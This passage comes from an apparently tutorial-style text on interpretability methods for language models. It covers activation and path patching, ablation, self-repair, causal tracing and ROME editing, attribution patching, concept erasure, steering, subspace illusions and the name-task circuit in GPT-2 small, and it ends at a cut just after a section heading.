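Patching can only reveal components whose output differs between the two runs. If a head raises the logits of all names equally on both sentences, copying its output from one to the other changes nothing, however much the network relies on it. The choice of corrupted sentence therefore determines which heads a researcher can find. For the clean sentence "Mary and John ... John gave", Heimersheim and Nanda's examples translate into these options:

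| Corrupted sentence | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Mary and John ... Mary gave" | The right name and its position in the opening pair |
| "John and Mary ... Mary gave" | The right name, but not its position |
| "Anna and Tom ... Paul gave" | All the names, and whether any name occurs twice |

Some heads may record only whether the right name came first or second. Such a head could have a large effect with the first corrupted sentence and none with the second. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because these narrow down what each component responds to, and broad changes for confirming a complete circuit.

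Zhang and Nanda found that this choice matters a great deal in GPT-2 small. They counted a head as detected if its patching effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The heads they looked for included three "name movers", which act at the last token and copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. When they corrupted only the repeated name in the last clause, they detected at most one of the three with any combination of method and measure. They detected all three with almost every combination when they instead corrupted the two names in the opening pair.

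They also compared two ways of corrupting a word. One replaces it with a similar word, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The other adds strong random noise to the word's initial vector. To see how the choice affects the search for factual knowledge, they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect of patching had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak nearly vanished when they replaced words. Across different settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word replacement did.

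One possible reason is that noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence for this in the name task. On clean sentences, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Replacing the repeated name swaps the roles of the two people but leaves this pattern intact. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name gave a recovery of 1.04 with replaced names, but only 0.49 with noise.

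Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are false. In some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave sharper peaks than adding noise. They recommend replacing words wherever possible because the corrupted input is then ordinary text.

Ablation doesn't require a second sentence, but the researcher still has to choose a replacement value. Suppose a head raises the logit of "Mary" by 2.5 on this sentence and by 2 on an average sentence. If we ignore how later layers react, setting the head's output to zero lowers the logit by 2.5, while setting it to its average lowers the logit by only 0.5. Zero ablation measures everything the head contributes, while mean ablation measures what it contributes beyond its usual output. Both measurements are legitimate, but they support different claims. Heimersheim and Nanda slightly prefer the mean because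 zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they prefer patching from a matched sentence to either.

### Choosing the output measure

The same patch can look important or negligible depending on how a researcher measures the output. Probabilities are especially hard to compare because they don't change in proportion to the logits. If "Mary" and "John" are the only candidates, raising the logit difference from −5 to −3 increases the probability of "Mary" from 0.7% to 4.7%. Raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73%, even though the head that causes the change may add the same vector in both cases.

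Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because a probability cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name. Zhang and Nanda's corrupted sentences already reduced the probability of the clean answer to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, so they missed one of the two heads, which scored −0.022. When the corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, as in "Anna and Tom ... Paul", the starting probability was 0.0005 and neither head was detectable. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads under either corruption when they measured the logit difference instead.

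The choice of measure also affects where in a sentence the network seems to process a fact. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching at the last token of a subject's name with the effect at its middle tokens. When they replaced words in the prompt, the effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

The logit difference can also rise when a patch merely disrupts the network. In the example with a clean value of 3 and a corrupted value of −1, suppose a patch leaves the network favouring neither name. The difference rises from −1 to 0, a recovery of 0.25, although the patch has restored nothing about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

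Accuracy is even less informative when many components each contribute a little. A patch that moves the logit difference from −1 to −0.1 leaves accuracy unchanged, while a smaller change from −0.1 to 0.1 turns a wrong answer into a right one. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several measures, and they trust the logit difference most when the results disagree. For questions about the network's output as a whole, they recommend the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

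### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what later components do. To detect this, researchers distinguish the component's direct effect from the total effect of ablating it. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to a token's logit. Because the final residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate this by applying the unembedding matrix to the component's output alone, with the normalisation held fixed. The total effect is the full change in the logit, including the effect of changes in later layers.

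*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared each layer's direct effect with the effect of ablating it, in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. It used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, ablating the layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would have done. This was unexpected, because ablation also deprives later layers of an input they may need.

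The reason was self-repair, in which later components compensate for the missing one. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

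Wang and colleagues had already removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and seen "backup" heads take over. They suspected the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would favor networks with backups. But DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout and it still self-repairs, so self-repair doesn't depend on dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit then falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads of models of several sizes and families, but it was usually incomplete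 and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the rest of the network overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation is not a response by any later head or neuron. Before the logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *S* is the original divisor and *S′* the new one, the logit changes by

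$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale makes up 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure only as a rough guide. The mechanism also depends on what replaces the head's output. They tested one head in a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor became smaller on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from random text, on 98.75% when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zero. Some apparent self-repair may therefore be a side effect of the intervention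 rather than a backup that the network learned.

Because of self-repair, a null effect can have quite different causes. McGrath and colleagues describe two of these causes with a toy model in which a component outputs *x*, a later component responds with *f*, and the result is *y* = *x* + *f*.

In erasure, *f* is always −*x*, so the result is 0 with or without the first component, which has no net influence on it. In self-repair, *f* is 0 as long as the first component works normally, but equals the missing value if a researcher sets *x* to zero. The ablation again doesn't change the result, even though the first component produced all of it in the original run.

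If ablating a component has no effect, the network does not need that component, at least on these inputs and when later layers can respond. The network may still have used the component in the original run. To check, a researcher can measure the direct effects of all later components before and after the ablation. Self-repair is usually partial, so ablating an important head generally still has some effect. Rushing and Nanda expect most errors to involve borderline heads, which a circuit analysis might wrongly include or leave out.

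### Tracing facts and editing them

Patching can show where an activation matters during a run, but researchers have also used it to decide where a network stores knowledge. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL completes statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They added noise to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and then restored clean activations at one layer and position at a time.

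Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at this token brought back at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the stream in early layers lost its effect when the MLP outputs at that token were held at their corrupted values, so the early layers seem to influence the answer through the MLP layers that follow.

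Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the network reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they changed the weights of one such layer using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). This method treats the layer's second matrix as a memory that returns a stored vector for each input vector. The edit changes the matrix so that it returns a vector that leads to "Paris" when given the input for "Space Needle", and changes its output for other inputs as little as possible. In a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer after 99.8% of edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the tracing on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to choose which layers to edit.

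The successful edits are evidence for the location only if edits elsewhere work less well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit, defined as the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME edits in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

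They then tested how well each quantity predicted an edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%, so knowing where tracing had located a particular fact barely improved the prediction from layer alone.

Hase and colleagues' edits scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, which leaves little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. But they report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also designed an editing task that closely matches causal tracing, in which the edit has to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing helped predict success on this task, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

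Tracing does not identify the weights a researcher should edit to change a fact. A successful edit at one layer is also much weaker evidence that the fact is stored there, because edits at most other layers succeed too. Edits may work at so many layers because every layer adds to the same residual stream. An edited layer could then add a strong signal for "Paris" even if the network normally gets "Seattle" from somewhere else.

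The claim about activations still holds. Restoring these activations after noise has corrupted the subject raises the probability of the right answer by the measured amount. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly distinguishes between where information takes effect during a run and which parameters it comes from.

Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggests that the peak in the middle MLP layers depends heavily on using noise. Researchers also often restore several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. A sharp peak may therefore reflect interactions between layers rather than the effect of the layer at its centre.

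### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching each component separately soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 36,864 MLP neurons, and each neuron needs its own run for every pair of sentences. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. A single backward pass computes the gradient for all activations.

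Let *M* be the output measure, *a* the component's activation in the run to be patched, and δ the difference between its replacement and *a*. Activation patching measures the left side of the formula below, and attribution patching uses the right side as an estimate:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from *a* to *a* + δ. Suppose *M* is *a*² and the patch changes *a* from 1 to 3. The true change in *M* is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at *a* = 1 is 2 and δ is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true change.

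Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where these errors come from in language models. By Taylor's theorem, the largest part of the error for small patches is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where the matrix *H*, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes. In the *a*² example, *H* is 2 and the term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, exactly the missing amount.

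Earlier attempts to correct the error used the curvature of the patched component, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error arises in later layers. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Corrections based on local curvature gave worse results than no correction.

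Their own correction adds the missing term for the whole network, which they can compute without constructing the full Hessian. If a patch is too large for one correction to be accurate, they divide it into smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five smaller steps |
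|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The correction works well on names in two of the three models. In the third, Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error, and even five steps help only a little. On facts, all the estimates remain poor.

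These errors can change which heads a researcher considers important. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

To find such cases without patching every component, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. A high ratio means the estimate may be unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose error exceeded 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

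For a short list of flagged heads, patching each head directly seems to take less computation than the correction and to be more accurate. By Zhang and Wang's count, the correction takes two backward passes per head and prompt, or ten with five steps. Direct patching takes one forward pass once the researcher has saved the activations, and it gives the exact effect.

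## Erasing, steering and patching a direction

Patching a whole head or layer replaces its entire output. To test whether the network uses one decoded property, a researcher has to change only that property in the activation.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by erasing that property from the activations, letting the network continue from the altered values, and measuring how much worse the network did its task.

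Their method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear probe for the property. It then removes from every activation the part that the probe reads. For a property with two values and a probe direction *w* of length one, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

This probe now gives the same answer for every input, but a new one may still succeed. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0.5) for singular nouns and (−1, −0.5) for plural ones, and the second number is so noisy that the probe relies almost entirely on the first. Removing the first number leaves averages of 0.5 and −0.5 in the second, which a new probe can use. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the two steps until the latest probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

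They applied this to the final layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 numbers. BERT could see each word and only had to repeat it, which it did with about 94% accuracy. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
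|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependence | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

A probe detected the start of a phrase much better than guessing, which would score 59%, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. The type of named entity was the easiest property to decode, but removing it lowered performance by only 11 points. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (about 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871).

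Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of directions removed varies greatly among them. The result for grammatical dependence is especially hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct dependence labels back and retrained its output step, accuracy recovered only to 73.78%, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

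The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because it involved few directions and the network clearly performed the task without them. But this holds only for the final layer and this task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing phrase boundaries from the final layer lowered its score by about one point, and removing them from the middle layers lowered it the most.

### Erasing with a single formula

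Iterative projection often removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that avoids this. It uses the fact that linear probes can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. This holds for any loss function that is convex in the probe's output, such as the logistic regression loss.

One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average activation, a linear probe can't beat one that gives the same output every time. A linear probe's average output on a group equals its output at the group's average activation, so its average output is the same for every group. With a convex loss, spreading the outputs around that average can't lower the expected loss.

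For a property with two values, let δ be the difference between the two groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. If Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

LEACE moves each activation along δ by an amount that makes the two averages equal. In the singular and plural noun example, a single step removes the differences in both numbers. LEACE changes the activations less, measured by mean squared distance, than any other linear map (with a constant shift allowed) that makes the averages equal.

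The choice of erasure method can change a study's conclusion. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing 18 tags from one layer at a time. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than guessing, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Iterative projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the damage done by random directions, so the peak at layer 6 may mostly come from removing unrelated information.

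LEACE damages activations so little that researchers can apply it to every layer in turn. In the language model LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the loss unchanged. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

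Even LEACE's figures may overstate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. Erasing that information raised Pythia 6.9B's loss from 0.64 to 3.57, whereas predicting from token frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.66. A network that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do at least that well. Some of the damage probably occurs because the later layers receive activations unlike any in training.

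Making the average activations for two labels equal can also leave some information about the label behind. Suppose that along some direction, activations for one label are always 0, while those for the other are 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But a random activation with the second label is higher than one with the first 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the erasure guarantee does not rule out a high AUROC. A nonlinear probe could separate the two labels perfectly by checking for zero, and an MLP layer could in principle do the same. If erasure has no effect, the network may still be using the property in a nonlinear form.

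### All of the property and nothing else

An ideal intervention would change all of the network's information about a property and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned these two demands into scores called completeness and selectivity. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure for probes.)

Canby and colleagues used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the missing verb should be "locks" rather than "lock". They intervened on the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and checked whether this disturbed information about the noun just before the gap, "keys". They tested this with separate probes trained on other sentences, chosen so that the two nouns' numbers varied independently.

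After a perfect erasure, the checking probe should give every value the same probability. For a property with *k* values, completeness is

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, d(\hat{P}, U),$$

where $\hat P$ is the probe's prediction, *U* gives each value an equal probability, and *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 90%, *d* is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Some methods instead switch the property to its other value. Their completeness is simply the probability that the probe gives to the new value. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in the prediction for the other noun, as a share of the largest possible change.

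The table gives scores in the final layer, with each method at the strength that best balances the two demands.

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | Erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Switches, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Switches, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| PGD | Switches, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 |

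Strengthening an intervention eventually reduced its selectivity, and no method fully met both requirements. The nonlinear methods scored highest overall in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep scored highest in layers 10 to 12.

AlterRep uses the same probes as iterative projection but pushes activations to the other side of the boundary instead of projecting them onto it. Canby and colleagues suggest that switching works better because it has a natural counterpart in text, such as changing "boy" to "boys". No English sentence has a subject without number, so erasure produces activations that correspond to no input. The checking probes were not trained on such activations, which may partly explain the low completeness. The selectivity scores cover only one other property, so an intervention could leave "keys" alone and still damage information about tense or meaning.

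*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same kind of scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia-70M, and found its own method more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on most tests.

### Adding a vector

Steering is a simpler intervention. A researcher adds a fixed vector *v* to the activations at some layer, scaled by a number α, and lets the network continue:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as prompts that a chatbot refuses and prompts that it answers. If steering with *v* makes the chatbot refuse more often, the result supports a claim about this vector, at this layer and strength, on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues accept that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it identifies *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will carry over to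 new kinds of prompts designed to get around refusals.

Steering can succeed even if the network never represents the concept as *v*. In the name task, if we ignore normalisation, the logit difference is $(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}) \cdot h$, where *h* is the final residual stream and each *u* is a name's vector in the unembedding matrix. Adding α times $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ to *h* therefore raises the logit difference by α times the squared length of that vector. This steering would work equally well if the network's other layers had random weights, so its success is not evidence about how GPT-2 small finds the right name.

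In earlier layers the effect is harder to predict, but a successful vector still isn't unique. As in attribution patching, the gradient *g* of an output measure gives the approximate effect of a small change, so adding α*v* changes the measure by about α(*g* · *v*). If *g* is (1, 0, 0), then the vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −3) all have the same approximate effect. In a residual stream with 768 numbers, the vectors that produce a given approximate effect fill a space of 767 dimensions. Some of these vectors would have different effects at larger values of α, and some would have different side effects on other behaviour.

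A direction that predicts well may steer badly. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues for cases where a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. This can happen because a probe is trained to find a direction that separates inputs, while steering depends on whether later layers respond to that direction.

Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, after they induced refusal by adding a direction and suppressed it by removing the same direction. Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several distinct directions, and regions of more than one dimension, can control refusal. Their result undermines the reading of "a single direction" as "the only direction", but the earlier interventions still had the effects that Arditi and colleagues measured.

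What such a direction represents is a separate question. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model refuses a request because it detects toxicity or because it detects something that accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A vector computed from refused and answered prompts contains every average difference between them, so it can combine toxicity with whatever accompanies it, just as a probe for truth can also pick up the word "not".

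### Patching along a direction

Patching along a direction seems safer than steering, because it uses a value that the network itself produced on another input. Let *v* have length one, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be a component's activations on inputs A and B. Patching from A into B along *v* gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patch keeps B's values for everything perpendicular to *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this kind of patch can mislead even when the output changes exactly as expected.

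A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the first number in a component's activation is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers use only the second number, which is always 0. The activation is then (1, 0) on input A, which contains the concept, and (−1, 0) on input B, which doesn't. Later layers get no information they can use about the concept from this component.

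Now suppose we patch along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The dot product with *v* is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, a difference of √2. The patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1), which moves the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second number has changed from 0 to 1, so later layers respond. Patching either axis alone would not have changed the output, nor would patching the whole activation, which would give (1, 0). The diagonal patch changes the output because it uses the difference between A and B on the first axis to change the second number, which affects later layers.

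Patching a direction can change a network's output even if the network normally carries the concept by another route. Makelov and colleagues' toy network copies its input *x* into the hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. Normally, only the third value carries the signal to the output. If *x* is −1 and a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run where *x* is 1, the hidden values become (0, 1, −1). The output is then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as if the researcher had patched the third value.

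MLP layers have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer maps 3,072 neurons to the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers or the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the name task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used optimisation to find the direction in this MLP's neurons that best changed the answer when they patched it between sentences with the two names in opposite orders. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both directions on new names and sentence templates.

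The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference on average. The patch in the middle row leaves out the part of the direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues approximated this as the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three name mover heads.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
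|---|---|---|
| Direction found by optimisation | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect vanished without the ignored part, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The residual stream direction was also close to the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78). The same search therefore found a misleading direction in the MLP and a well-supported one in the residual stream, and only the extra tests distinguished them.

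The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits to a fact succeed at almost any layer. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that made the model complete a statement about one subject with the answer for another. The effect again disappeared when they removed the ignored part or patched the whole layer. They also showed that, for many middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention almost completely failed to produce the new answer. An edit may therefore succeed by activating a pathway through the layer that the model doesn't normally use.

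### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so a test based on it could reject good ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but say the examples have moved the field forward.

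The two-dimensional case shows why the definition is open to dispute. The activation (*x*, 0) can also be described by its values along the two diagonals, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both values equal *x*/√2, and the diagonals have opposite effects on the output, which cancel. Under this description, the patched diagonal carries the concept, and the patch only stops the other diagonal from cancelling its effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative and note that in their toy network the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on the choice of axes.

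They consider it implausible for real networks, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a cancelling pair. Their strongest evidence is that they found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which were never trained to carry the name's position. A successful patch along an optimised direction is therefore weak evidence of what a layer normally does, unless patching the whole layer has a similar effect.

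That last condition concerns the general assumption that the patch does not activate a parallel route that is dormant in normal runs. Lin and Liu list this among the assumptions that patching studies usually leave unstated.

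## Circuits: claims about which parts carry a behaviour

Patching a head or a direction tests one place in a network at a time, but a claim about a circuit covers many components and the connections between them. To make such a claim precise, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are its components. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output is part of the second node's input. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges.

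The residual stream makes the graph very dense, because each component's output is part of the input to every later component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the nodes are the initial vectors, the heads, the MLP layers and the logits, and each head has separate edges for its queries, keys and values.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it cannot test a single edge. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to do this. For example, path patching can test whether head 8.6 in GPT-2 small affects the answer by changing the query of head 9.9, and therefore which tokens head 9.9 attends to. (Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 8.6 is the seventh head in the ninth layer.)

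1. Run the network on the clean sentence and on the matched sentence with three unrelated names, and save every head's output in both runs.
2. Run it on the clean sentence again, holding every head at its clean output except head 8.6, which gets its output from the other sentence. The MLP layers and the normalisation compute as usual. Save the query that head 9.9 would now have.
3. Run it on the clean sentence once more, replacing only head 9.9's query with the saved one, and record the logit difference.

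The second step blocks every route from head 8.6 to head 9.9 that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" edge in this method can include computation by an MLP layer. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

### The circuit for the name task

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They patched the path from each head to the logits and found that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 raise the logit difference most. These heads are the name movers, and on average they put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by each head's weights and then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.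 Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the loss when the network makes mistakes during training.

Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that change the name movers' queries and found four, in layers 7 and 8. These heads act at the last token, attend mostly to the second "John", and reduce the name movers' attention to the first "John". They named them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the last clause.

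These four heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The results roughly fit

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

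where *p* is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is the same for the name signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. So both signals matter, and position matters more.

Tracing back again from the S-inhibition heads' values led to two groups of heads at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the token after it, "went". In other text, induction heads help continue repeated sequences by raising the logit of "B" when "A" comes up again after an earlier "A B". Here their output seems to point to the first "John". The induction heads rely on previous token heads, which copy information about each token to the position after it.

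| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Copy the right name into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last token | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Locate the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Locate the first "John" through the next token |
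| Previous token | 2 | Token after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Replace ablated name movers |

Some roles have less support than others. Wang and colleagues describe three of the duplicate token and induction heads as "fuzzy", with blurred attention patterns. They did not work out how the induction heads produce a position signal, and they list several checks on these two classes that they did not have time to run.

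Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by first ablating all three name movers, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching in the damaged network and picked the eight heads with the largest direct effects that did not already belong to another class. In the undamaged network, only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend to both names equally and two favour one of the mentions of "John". The circuit's 26 heads therefore include some that the network normally uses and others that it would use if some of those were missing.

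The 26 heads in the circuit also need the MLP layers to produce the behaviour, and nobody has explained the role of those layers. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running throughout. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

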